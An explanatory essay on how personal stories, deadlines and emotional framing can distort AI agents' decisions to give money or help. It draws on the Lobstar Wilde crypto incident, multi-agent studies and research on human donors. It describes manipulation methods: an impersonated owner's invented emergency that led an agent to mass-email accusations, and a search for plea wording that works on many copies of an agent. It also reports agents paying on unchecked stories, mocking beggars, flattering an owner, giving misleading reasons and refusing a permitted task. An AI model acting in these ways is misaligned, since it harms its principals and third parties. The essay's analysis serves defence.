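# How personal stories, invented deadlines and emotional pressure can distort an AI agent's decisions to help

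## AI agents that receive requests for help

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can browse the web, send messages, run other software and, increasingly, spend money. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began letting customers connect an agent to their accounts to trade and make payments within limits the customer chooses (Torpey, *Coinbase Says Let the AI Agents Trade Fartcoin*, 2026). An agent that holds money and reads messages from strangers will sooner or later be asked for some. The sender can describe a sick child, a deadline tonight or growing desperation, appeals that have long worked on clerks, relatives and donors. These stories are often true, but they can also make a need seem more probable or more severe without giving the agent any evidence that it is. Psychologists have studied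 this distortion in human donors for decades, and researchers now test for it in language models.

One such request became briefly famous in February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had set up a crypto trading agent called Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. He gave it an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers then launched a memecoin, a cryptocurrency created mostly as a joke and for speculation, in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. A few days later, a user called treasure David replied to one of the agent's posts, saying that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster like the agent and that he needed 4 SOL, about $300, for the treatment. The agent sent him all its memecoins, about 53 million tokens, as SolanaFloor recounted in *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

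In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traces the size of the payment to a crash, and the details don't support blaming excessive sympathy. An overlong tool name had made the agent's conversation impossible to load, so Pash started a new one. The agent recovered its personality and habits from files and old transcripts, but not the knowledge that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth of tokens for treasure David, checked its balance after the purchase instead of before, and mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought.

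There are other explanations for the transfer. One onlooker guessed that the software had read millions of tokens as thousands, according to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*. The summary in the OECD's incident database, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), is labelled "AI generated" and attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. Pash had the logs and gives by far the most specific account, but also has the most to explain. In all these accounts, about $300 of the transfer was a response to the plea and the rest was a mistake.

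Even the $300 had little to do with pity. After reading Georges Bataille on the squandering of wealth, the agent had made a habit of sending small sums to people who begged in its replies and then mocking them in public. Pash describes the arrangement as running on "charity and humiliation in equal measure". After the transfer, the agent posted that it had meant to send a beggar four dollars, and that giving a fortune to a man whose uncle had tetanus had made it laugh harder than anything else in its three days of life.

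The size of the loss is uncertain as well. ForkLog values the tokens at about $250,000. ITC.ua gives the same figure for when they were sent and about $442,000 for the peak, after the story had spread and pushed the price up. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and got roughly $40,000 because there were so few buyers. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The possible motive was that trading in the coin earned fees for the agent's wallet, which held over $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Nobody has produced evidence of a stunt beyond this motive.

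So the incident is poor evidence that sympathy moves language models, but it is decent evidence that an agent with real money can pay a stranger because of a story it hasn't checked. Pash calls the story made up. The agent had no way of knowing that when it paid, and nothing in Pash's account suggests that it asked a question or looked anything up first.

### Who asks, who holds and who loses

A case like this involves three parties. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here Pash. The requester is the person or agent asking for help, here treasure David. The holder is the agent that controls the money or other resource, here Lobstar Wilde. When the holder makes a mistake, the principal usually bears the loss, because blockchain transfers are irreversible and the companies that supply the models accept only limited responsibility. *Holding Agents Accountable with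 Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), which cites Pash's post, notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

The requester may be another AI agent. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes a hypothetical lending service run by an agent, and a customer who sends their own agent to negotiate a loan. Each agent acts for a human principal.

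Requesters sometimes lie about who they are. In one test from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posed as an agent's owner, made up an emergency about a serious act by a named man, and told the agent to act on it and spread the word. The agent replied that it was acting immediately. It emailed its full mailing list and recipients outside it, and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Because the researcher was impersonating the owner, it's hard to tell how much the agent was responding to the invented emergency and how much it was obeying its supposed owner. The test also shows that requesters ask for actions as well as money.

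AI agents handle many kinds of requests for help. A shop's agent decides on refunds, and a help desk agent decides whether to restore access to a locked-out user. An agent that talks to the public may have to decide whether to refer a caller to emergency services. Agents also decide whether to give their time to other agents. Cassel and colleagues tested five models in seven work situations. In one, an agent had just enough places in a shared computing queue to finish its jobs before a deadline, but a second agent could run nothing unless the first gave up some of them. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to do so. In another, an agent working on a coding task saw on a shared message channel that a peer was struggling with a difficult mathematical proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered practical help in 29% of sessions, more often than any other model.

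A model's generosity in one form did not predict its generosity in another. Claude Opus 4.8 gave comfort freely but resources less freely, while GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Grok readily gave up its place in the queue but never comforted the struggling peer. A model's record with money may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will respond when somebody asks for its time.

The evidence an agent requires should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Even weak evidence should be enough for a referral to an ambulance service, because the referral takes almost no effort and withholding it from a person who needs it could be fatal. A large, irreversible payment should require stronger evidence. Requests for account access are harder to judge because a wrong decision often harms a third person, the account's real owner.

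### Eleven agents and five dollars

*AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, by Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues, describes a small experiment that gives a rough idea of how readily agents part with money when nobody is pleading. The paper was written for SIGBOVIK, a computer science conference devoted to jokes, but the money was real. The researchers gave each of eleven agents the details of a card loaded with $5. Their message, which did not mention charity, called the card a thank-you gift and told the agent to spend the money on whatever it liked and report back.

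Seven of the eleven agents refused. GPT-5.1, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, treated the gift as a security breach and advised the researchers to freeze the card. Minimax 2.5 concluded that the gift involved credit card fraud. Claude Opus 4.6, which had access to the folder containing the draft paper, worked out that it was part of a study and still declined. An eighth agent accepted the task and then stalled. The remaining three each gave the money to a different organization: the Wikimedia Foundation, with a human completing the payment; the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; and Médecins Sans Frontières.

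Cesarano and colleagues take the donations as an encouraging sign about the models' values, but three payments are weak evidence for that. Each setup ran once, and several of the eleven were the same product in a different configuration. The prompt also asked every agent to explain its choice afterwards, and a donation is one of the easiest choices to justify. The two agents that chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Médecins Sans Frontières were the same ChatGPT browser agent, with and without its stored memory of the account's owner, a security researcher. The agent with the memory explicitly wrote that its choice suited the owner's field. With one run of each, chance could explain the difference, but Cesarano and colleagues themselves interpret it as flattery.

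The agents' reasons for refusing are more useful. They cited card numbers, fraud and having no wants of their own. None of them weighed anyone's need, since nobody in the experiment had one. Such refusals depend on the setting and can disappear when a company builds an agent to handle payments. The same paper notes that a Claude model had run a small shop at Anthropic for weeks, buying stock and setting prices. An agent with permission to spend can no longer rely on a blanket refusal and has to judge the request.

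### The estimate of need

That judgement is the estimate of need: how likely the holder thinks a claimed need is to be real, and how severe it takes the need to be. The two parts trade off against each other. Suppose an agent helps whenever the probability that the need is real, multiplied by the value of relieving it, exceeds the cost of helping. If the tetanus treatment would be worth $10,000 to the uncle, a 4% chance that the uncle exists is enough to justify sending $320, since 4% of $10,000 is $400. A requester who can't make the story more believable can therefore make it more terrible, which costs nothing. (An agent that noticed this would lower its probability for terrible stories from strangers, and it should.)

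A framing cue is a feature of a request, such as a name, a deadline or a plea, that can change the response without changing the evidence. In a task about sharing purchased resources, Cassel and colleagues separately varied which model the peer agent was and which model the label said it was. Claude Opus 4.8 shared with GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. The label affected how often Claude shared, while the peer's actual model made no significant difference. Claude usually didn't mention the label when it gave its reasons. It cited efficiency when it shared and the need to concentrate on its own task when it didn't, so an agent's explanation of its decision is unreliable evidence of which cue influenced it.

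Distress is harder to classify. In another experiment, the same researchers made Claude choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a peer. The peer sent a single message, which the researchers scripted at five levels of distress. Claude kept working when the distress was moderate or lower, but was extremely likely to help at the two highest levels. In one of those two messages, the peer said it was hours into the task, completely stuck and feeling like a failure. The feeling may be a framing cue, but the hours and the lack of progress are facts about the need, and an agent could sensibly respond to them. Cassel and colleagues regard sensitivity to distress as plausibly reasonable, but this experiment can't show whether it is, because the messages differed in information as well as emotion.

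The identifiable victim effect, the best-known framing effect in the study of charity, is the tendency to give more to one specific, described person than to an anonymous group in equal hardship. For example, a description of one uncle with tetanus may draw a donation when a figure for yearly tetanus cases would not. The description could make the donor more confident that the need is real and serious, or it could make the donor care more without changing that estimate. Both are problems for an agent spending somebody else's money. Better checking helps correct a mistaken belief about the need, but it does nothing about a shift in priorities that the principal never asked for.

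### When framing is an exploit

Framing counts as an exploit when a requester uses it to raise the agent's estimate of need above what the evidence supports. Suppose a refund agent's records justify a 30% chance that a customer's hardship claim is true, and the customer adds a photograph of a child and a midnight deadline, neither of which the agent can check. The framing is an exploit if the photograph and deadline carry no information about whether the claim is true but lead the agent to act as if the chance were 60%.

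Someone with a real but modest problem who invents a deadline is still exploiting the agent, because the definition doesn't require the whole story to be false. Plenty of framing is innocent. People in trouble write emotionally, mention their children, and sometimes face real deadlines, so a moving plea may itself be a little evidence of need. An agent that overreacts to a plea written without any intent to manipulate has made an error, but it hasn't been exploited. It is just as important to avoid the opposite error, in which a person who describes a desperate situation in flat, careful prose gets less help than the evidence warrants.

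Manipulating an agent into granting help differs from the better-known problem of jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its developer has prohibited, such as instructions for a weapon. A filter can check for prohibited output. But a request for a refund or a small grant looks legitimate, and the principal may have given the agent the job of granting such requests. An honest requester and a dishonest one could send identical messages, whether they make their case in one message or build up pressure over several.

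Fixed rules have the same problem. Hua and colleagues distinguish between policies that a program can check against a record of the agent's actions, such as a ban on paying a certain account, and policies that somebody has to interpret. A limit of $320 per payment is the first kind. It would have saved Lobstar Wilde's fortune, but it would still have allowed the agent to send $320 because of a story that nobody had verified.

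## How much a moving plea says about real need

The rule that an agent should help only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost can be written as pB > C. Here p is the probability that the need is real, C is the cost of helping, and B is the benefit if the need is real, measured as the most the principal would pay, in dollars, to bring it about for certain. When the budget is limited, the money must also have no better use. Spending $300 for an expected benefit of $500 meets the first condition but fails the second if another request offers an expected benefit of $800 for the same $300.

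Framing can raise p or B, or it can leave both unchanged and raise w, the weight the agent gives this person's welfare relative to other people's. The agent then compares wpB with C, where w is 1 for someone who gets no special treatment. If p is 10% and B is $2,000, the expected benefit is $200, too little to justify a $300 payment. If a photograph leads the agent to count this requester's welfare double, the $200 becomes $400 and the agent pays, although its beliefs about the need haven't changed. Unequal weights are legitimate when the principal sets them, as when a children's charity tells its agent to favour children.

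### What a vivid story does to the odds

How much a story should change the estimated chance that a plea is true depends on how often true and false pleas contain stories like it. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 pleas, of which 100 are true. Before reading any of them, it should give each a 10% chance of being true. Now suppose a vivid story appears in 80% of the true pleas and 80% of the false ones. That makes 80 true vivid pleas and 720 false ones, so a vivid plea still has a 10% chance of being true. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a piece of evidence appears when a claim is true as when it is false, is 1. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change the estimate, however moving it is.

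If practised liars tell better stories than frightened people do, vivid stories might appear in 60% of true pleas and 90% of false ones. Out of 100 true pleas and 900 false ones, the agent would then see 60 true vivid pleas and 810 false ones. A vivid story would be a slight reason for doubt, because it would lower the probability that a plea is true from 10% to about 7%.

The agent could instead find the hospital's number for itself and call to check that the patient exists and owes the money. Suppose the hospital confirms 70% of true pleas and 2% of false ones. The false confirmations might happen because a stranger has borrowed a real patient's name. The confirmed group then contains 70 true pleas and 18 false ones, so p rises from 10% to about 80%. The likelihood ratio is 35. It would be far lower if the agent called a number supplied in the message, because an accomplice could answer.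 When the hospital doesn't confirm the story, p drops to about 3%, but that group includes 30 of the 100 honest requesters.

The quick way to do these sums is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 35 gives 35 to 9. The ratios are hard to know because they will vary from one setting to another, and a principal can estimate them only from past requests that were eventually found to be true or false.

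### Bigger claims on the same evidence

Suppose helping a requester's sick uncle costs $300 and has a 10% chance of producing the claimed benefit. If that benefit is $1,000, the expected benefit is $100, so the agent declines. The requester then rewrites the message to say that the illness threatens the uncle's life, but adds no evidence. If the agent now accepts a claimed benefit of $5,000, the expected benefit is $500 and it pays. Any claimed benefit above $3,000 would have worked, and a requester who knows roughly how the agent decides can aim for that figure.

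Philosophers have studied an extreme version of this trick. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal thinks a stranger has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping such a promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal sensibly replies that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise of 100. But he then makes the mistake of agreeing to a fixed probability, 1 in 10 quadrillion, that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however generous. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one. Pascal hands over the wallet after the mugger adds that some "sweet little orphans" will also benefit.

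Baumann (2009), replying to Bostrom, notes that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has named the probability, so the mugger can always choose a prize big enough to make paying look worthwhile. A requester who has learned an agent's payment rule has the same advantage.

For ordinary requests, p should usually fall as the claimed stakes rise, because serious needs are rarer than modest ones and a liar can choose the figure. In the example, a drop in p from 10% to below 6% is enough for the agent to turn down the $5,000 claim. Suppose 20% of true pleas and 40% of false ones claim that much. The likelihood ratio is then one half, so p falls to about 5.3% and the expected benefit is $263, less than the $300 cost.

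People disagree about how steep the discount should be. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which gave the problem its name, points out that a claim can grow in size much faster than it grows in complexity. If an agent lowers its probability only for complicated stories, it has no defence against a simple story about an enormous number. The economist Robin Hanson responded by proposing what became known as a leverage penalty, a discount that grows with the stakes somebody claims to control. According to Wikipedia's entry *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could rule out claims probable enough to deserve attention.

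That objection is also serious for claims the size of a hospital bill. Some people really do need $5,000, and a fixed penalty on large claims would fall hardest on those in the worst trouble. But evidence can overcome a discount based on likelihood ratios. If the hospital confirms the $5,000 claim, the probability that it is true rises from 5.3% to about 66%, and the expected benefit is over $3,000.

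The agent also needs evidence for B, the benefit of helping if the hardship is real. Suppose that when requesters with real hardships say help is worth $5,000, only one in four is right, and for the rest it is worth $1,000. The agent should then set B at the average, $2,000. If p is 10%, pB is $200, which is too low to justify paying. The charity evaluator GiveWell takes a similar attitude to much larger grants. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) defends GiveWell's preference for strong evidence over high apparent expected value, against donors who act on whatever number an explicit formula produces. The test pB > C is still right, but only if the agent doesn't simply accept the requester's figure for B.

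### When words are evidence

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that take no money or effort to send and that the receiver can't verify. A plea from an anonymous account comes close to this. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, shows that if the sender always wants the same answer, as someone asking for money usually does, the messages carry no information in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. If a phrase raised the chance of a yes, liars would use it too, and it would no longer distinguish them from honest senders.

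*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different decision. In the model, the sender won't reveal the exact truth but may truthfully give a range that contains it, and messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

In one of Wolitzky's examples, converted here to dollars, people may need $0, $250, $500 or $750. The holder of the money wants to give each person exactly what they need, and everybody wants $187.50 more than that. If the holder believed exact figures, somebody who needed nothing would claim $250, because that is closer than $0 to the $187.50 they want. People therefore can't be relied on to report exact needs, but they may still say honestly whether their need is "small" ($0 or $250) or "large" ($500 or $750). That depends on whether somebody who needs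 $250, and would like $437.50, does better by saying "small". If most small needs are $250 and most large ones are $750, the holder pays close to those amounts, and "small" gets this person nearer to $437.50. If all four needs are equally common, the holder pays $125 for "small" and $625 for "large", so this person does better by lying and saying "large".

Even a requester who always wants a yes may have no reason to lie about some things. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who only wants to make a sale can truthfully say which of two products is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a person who will get $300 for either rent or medicine can honestly say which is more urgent. This honesty is fragile, since a requester who could resell the medicine would have a reason to ask for it even if rent were more urgent.

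An agent should give more weight to an unsupported message from a colleague with the same principal than to one from a stranger, because colleagues share losses. Two agents working for one company both lose if it wastes computing time, but agents negotiating a loan for opposite sides don't share that loss.

A plea is better evidence of need when its details can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Most real pleas fall between the two. A hospital's name is unverified until somebody calls, but anyone who gives a false one risks being caught. Refusing to name the hospital is slight evidence against the claim, though honest people also refuse for privacy reasons.

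An emotional plea can be evidence of real need when the writer would risk something by faking it. Someone who posts a false plea under their own name, where relatives and an employer will read it, may lose those people's good opinion, while someone who posts the same words from an account created that morning risks nothing. The plea under a real name is a costly signal, meaning that liars have more to lose or less to gain by sending it than honest people do.

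### Begging in the nest

Biologists have spent decades studying a similar problem, in which a parent bird must decide which of several loudly begging chicks is really in need. In 1991 Charles Godfray proposed an influential model in which chicks beg honestly. In the model, begging harder reduces a chick's chances of surviving and reproducing, and the reduction is the same whether the chick is hungry or full. A hungry chick gains more from the next mouthful, so it begs harder, and parents can infer its hunger from the intensity of its begging.

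The model has not held up well as a general account. Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Cotton (1998), in *Instability of signaling resolution models of parent–offspring conflict*, simulated the evolution of begging and found that populations starting at the honest equilibrium quickly left it. Royle, Parker and Hartley (2002), in *Begging for control*, pointed out that the field evidence for honest begging fits equally well with models in which chicks rather than parents control who gets the food. Evidence that begging harms the chicks is also hard to find. One study's result is its title, *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*.

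However, an honest signal may not need to harm the sender. In *One problem, too many solutions*, Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019) let the harm from begging depend on the chick's condition and found infinitely many honest equilibria, including some in which begging itself benefits honest chicks. Begging stays honest because exaggerating would leave a chick worse off. By the same reasoning, honest people asking for help don't have to suffer to be believed, as long as dishonest ones stand to lose something, such as an account or a reputation.

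Begging gives spotless starling parents only a rough guide to how hungry their chicks are. In *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) filmed 24 wild broods and also tested chicks in a laboratory 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. Hungrier chicks begged harder, but in the wild broods, posture and calls together removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about how long a chick had gone without food. The laboratory chicks tended to go straight to their most intense posture and then relax, so begging separated the very hungry from the recently fed but revealed little about chicks in between.

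Parent birds don't always favour the chicks that beg most. Caro, Griffin and colleagues (2016), in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds*, compared studies of 143 species and found that parents did not do so in 17 of the 61 species with data on the question. When food was scarce, parents paid less attention to begging and more to body size, which a chick can't fake. An agent shouldn't copy them, because those parents were often feeding the strongest chick and letting the neediest starve. But chicks should have more reason to be honest than strangers who message an agent. Chicks share genes with their parents and siblings, so they lose something when they take food that others need more. A stranger has no such stake in the agent's other requesters.

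### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely that the whole story is true, because each added detail could be false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody's uncle is ill. If one in five such uncles has tetanus, and half of those must pay the clinic tonight, the chance that the uncle is ill with tetanus and must pay tonight is 1%. People often judge the more detailed story more probable anyway, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

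When someone asks an agent for money to help a sick uncle, the agent needs to know whether the uncle is ill and the money would help. It doesn't usually need every detail of the story to be true. The requester's ability to supply details may be evidence of real need, since someone sitting in a hospital knows the ward and the doctor's name, while a liar has to invent them and keep them consistent. But details make the need more likely to be real only to the extent that liars find them harder to produce, and a language model can produce any number of them in seconds. Details the agent can verify are still useful if it sometimes checks them. If it never does, requesters will learn that a made-up case number works as well as a real one.

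People are bad at this kind of discounting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy issues. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in how far people's opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of false claims participants heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. These were policy arguments, not pleas for money, so they are only indirect evidence about hardship stories, but they suggest that many unverified specifics together persuade people whether or not they are true.

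### Pleas that cost almost nothing to write

The same experiments show how quickly AI can now write persuasive text. Champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models averaged 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to roughly human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters they had coached.

In one experiment, participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what donations achieve and not to tell a sad story. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence. The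 canvassers earned £140 an hour, so each conversation cost about £23. When the researchers offered participants a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either.

Short written appeals show a much smaller gap. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six social media posts, each asking for donations to a different real cancer charity, and let them give away any part of a 10-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. In the first experiment, 16 students and postgraduates with training in behavioural science wrote the other half. GPT-4.5's posts drew an average of 14.2% of the bonus each, and theirs drew 12.7%. In the second, the human writers were 164 members of the public, who could win a $10 prize for the most effective posts. GPT-4.5's posts averaged 13.3% and theirs 10.5%. Tailoring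 a post to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion raised donations in the second experiment but not in the first.

A difference of two or three tenths of a cent per post is tiny, and none of the human writers in that study was a professional fundraiser. But a false plea only has to be about as effective as a good human appeal and cost almost nothing, and both papers support that point. They tested appeals for real charities on human donors, so neither measures how easily a fraudulent plea would move an AI agent.

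Good writing stops being evidence of effort once a language model can produce it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this in hiring on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs. Before language models became common, applicants who tailored their proposals closely to the job were more likely to complete it, and employers knew this. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

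Galdin and Silbert also simulated the older market with the written signal removed. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Similarly, people in real trouble probably get less help now that anybody can produce the careful letter that once set them apart. Nobody has measured this for pleas, and an honest person who writes badly may gain from a model's help.

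### One policy, many copies

A con artist has to find a new approach for each human donor, because one responds to a sick child, another to a stranded traveller, and a third has heard both stories before. AI agents are much more alike, since thousands of them may run on the same model with similar instructions and so respond to pleas in much the same way. Principals customise their agents, and an agent's answers vary from one run to the next, but wording that works unusually well on one agent will probably work on many others that run on the same model.

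A requester can gain more by experimenting on an agent with many copies than on different people. Suppose somebody tries 2,000 versions of a plea at a cent each and finds one that reliably gets $300. The search costs $20, and sending the winning version to 500 copies of the agent brings in $150,000. With 500 different people, the requester would have to repeat most of the search for each one. The money goes to whoever finds the wording, regardless of need. Lobstar Wilde made the search even easier by answering beggars in public, where anybody could see which ones it paid.

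When a phrase persuades an agent to help, liars can copy it, which makes it weaker evidence of real need. Suppose a phrase once appeared in 60% of true pleas and 20% of false ones, so that seeing it raised the probability that a plea was true from 10% to 25%. If the phrase spreads to 90% of false pleas while still appearing in 60% of true ones, it should lower that probability to about 7%. An agent still using the old ratio will favour people who have studied how it responds.

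A rise in false pleas makes even good evidence less reliable. If easy money attracts ten times as many false pleas in the earlier example of 100 true and 900 false, the hospital still confirms 70 of the true ones, but at the same 2% error rate it now confirms 180 false ones. A confirmed plea's chance of being true falls from 80% to 28%. For a $1,000 need, the expected benefit falls from about $800 to $280, so the agent should turn down a $300 request that it would previously have been right to grant. Honest requesters are worse off because other people learned that asking works, even though their own requests haven't changed.

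## What a named victim does to human donors

Research on named victims grew out of an observation by the economist Thomas Schelling. In a 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths, he imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that strangers would flood the post office with small donations for her, but that few would give money if they heard that Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate without a sales tax, causing a few more preventable deaths. In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours stuck in a Texas well, and the public sent her family more than $700,000.

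*Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) lists four differences between Schelling's patients that might explain the response. The girl is vivid, because donors know her age and the colour of her hair. Her death is certain if nobody pays, while the hospital deaths are only predicted. She is the whole group at risk, so saving her saves 100% of it, while the hospital deaths are a tiny share of all patients. Finally, she is already ill, while the future patients are still well.

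To separate these explanations, Jenni and Loewenstein gave 127 people pairs of short scenarios that differed mainly in one respect. Most people rated the scenarios one at a time. Vividness had no effect. Of these raters, 8 gave a higher priority to rescuing a young secretary on her way to see her parents, and 13 to rescuing an anonymous crash victim. Proportion had the clearest effect. Raters preferred, by 44 to 13, saving all 25 people who would die at one highway interchange to saving 25 of the 50,000 who die on the roads nationwide. A separate group who compared the two programmes side by side agreed, by 21 to 3. Certainty mattered only to people who rated the scenarios separately, and raters slightly preferred prevention to rescue.

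A second study, at Pittsburgh's airport, again found no effect of vividness, even with a news story and a photograph of a man trapped in a collapsed garage. Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that proportion might explain the whole effect. However, they had asked people how important a rescue was and had not asked them for money. They also conceded that a plan to fix one interchange may sound more believable than a plan to find 25 lives among 50,000.

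### A family already chosen

A name or photograph always carries some information, so a donor who gives more to a named girl may just like helping girls. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by determining who would receive the money without telling donors anything about that person. In a laboratory experiment, students started with $10 each, and half of them lost it in a draw. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, identified only by a number. Donors who drew the number just before choosing how much to give gave $3.42 on average, while those who knew they would draw it just afterwards gave $2.12.

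Small and Loewenstein then ran a study with a real charity. They paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 each for a survey and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for poor families. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen one of them or that it would choose one later, but it never said which family. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it hadn't.

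The laboratory result is more informative about estimates of need. Every student knew that the loser had lost exactly $10, so drawing a number can't have made the need seem more probable or more severe. If the result is real, the students must have given more weight to the loser's welfare, which is the w of the previous section. In *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity*, Cryder and Loewenstein treat this as an example of a wider pattern in which people give more when the recipient seems more concrete.

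### Rokia and the famine

The most famous experiments on the subject compared giving to one hungry child with giving to statistical victims, people whom donors know only as numbers. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to complete a survey about technology, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali who faced severe hunger, and a promise that the money would go to her. The other had figures, such as the number of Ethiopians who needed food immediately (11 million). People sealed whatever they wanted to give in an envelope.

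In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants began by reading a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. Among those who hadn't read it, Rokia's letter raised $2.83 per person and the statistics raised $1.17. Among those who had, the amounts were $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson almost closed the gap by cutting gifts to Rokia by about half. The nine-cent increase in gifts to the other famine victims was not statistically significant.

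The second experiment, with 99 people, tested whether the lesson had hinted that giving to a named child was a mistake. Half read that people give "more" to individuals, and the other half read that people give "less" to statistics. The wording made no difference, and all four groups averaged between $1.00 and $1.43. Everyone read some version of the lesson, so this experiment can't independently show that teaching lowers donations.

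The third experiment, with 159 people, tested Rokia's story and the famine figures separately and together in one letter. People who read only the story gave $2.38 on average, those who read only the figures gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Learning that millions of others were hungry made people give less to Rokia.

In the fourth study, the researchers replaced the teaching with exercises meant to change how 165 people were thinking. Some worked through sums, such as how far an object moving at five feet a minute travels in 360 seconds. Others wrote down what they felt on hearing words like "baby". People who had written about feelings gave Rokia $2.34 on average, while those who had done arithmetic gave her $1.19. Donations to the famine victims averaged about $1.50 after either exercise.

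Small and colleagues conclude that careful thought reduces sympathy for an individual victim without creating sympathy for larger groups. Their data on feelings only partly support this. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, although feelings predicted donations most closely among those who read about her without the lesson. The letters also differed in what a donation could achieve, since a couple of dollars might feed one girl for a while but would make no visible difference to a famine. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the difference in donations, but reply that doing a few sums beforehand shouldn't have changed what a donation could achieve.

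Teaching donors about the bias made them more consistent, but the hungry received less. Averaged over both letters, the lesson cut donations from $2.00 to $1.31. Small and colleagues suggest that the favouritism may be a tolerable second best, if people who felt no special sympathy for a named victim like Rokia would give nothing. This argument is stronger for donors than for agents, because donors in the experiment kept whatever they didn't give, while an agent with a fixed relief budget can spend what it withholds from Rokia on somebody else.

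Thinking harder doesn't always make people less generous. Small and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which Skitka and colleagues asked people to judge which AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. Political liberals distracted by another task favoured patients they didn't blame for their infection, while liberals who could concentrate helped patients equally whether or not they blamed them.

### One child or eight

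Rokia differed from the famine victims in having a name and in being just one person. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, tested the two differences separately. They told 247 students in Jerusalem about either one dying child or eight, and said that saving the child or the whole group would take 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000. Each shekel given to the group would therefore have helped save eight times as many children. Students said they would give 84 shekels to one child with a name, age and photograph, and 47 to one anonymous child. For the eight children, they offered 43 shekels with names and photographs and 44 without. Identifying victims raises giving mainly when there is only one, a pattern called the singularity effect.

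In a second study, the students also rated their emotions. The single identified child made them more worried, upset and sad than any of the alternatives. Their ratings of sympathy and compassion didn't follow the same pattern. Kogut and Ritov therefore attribute the extra generosity to distress, which suggests donors give partly to relieve their own discomfort.

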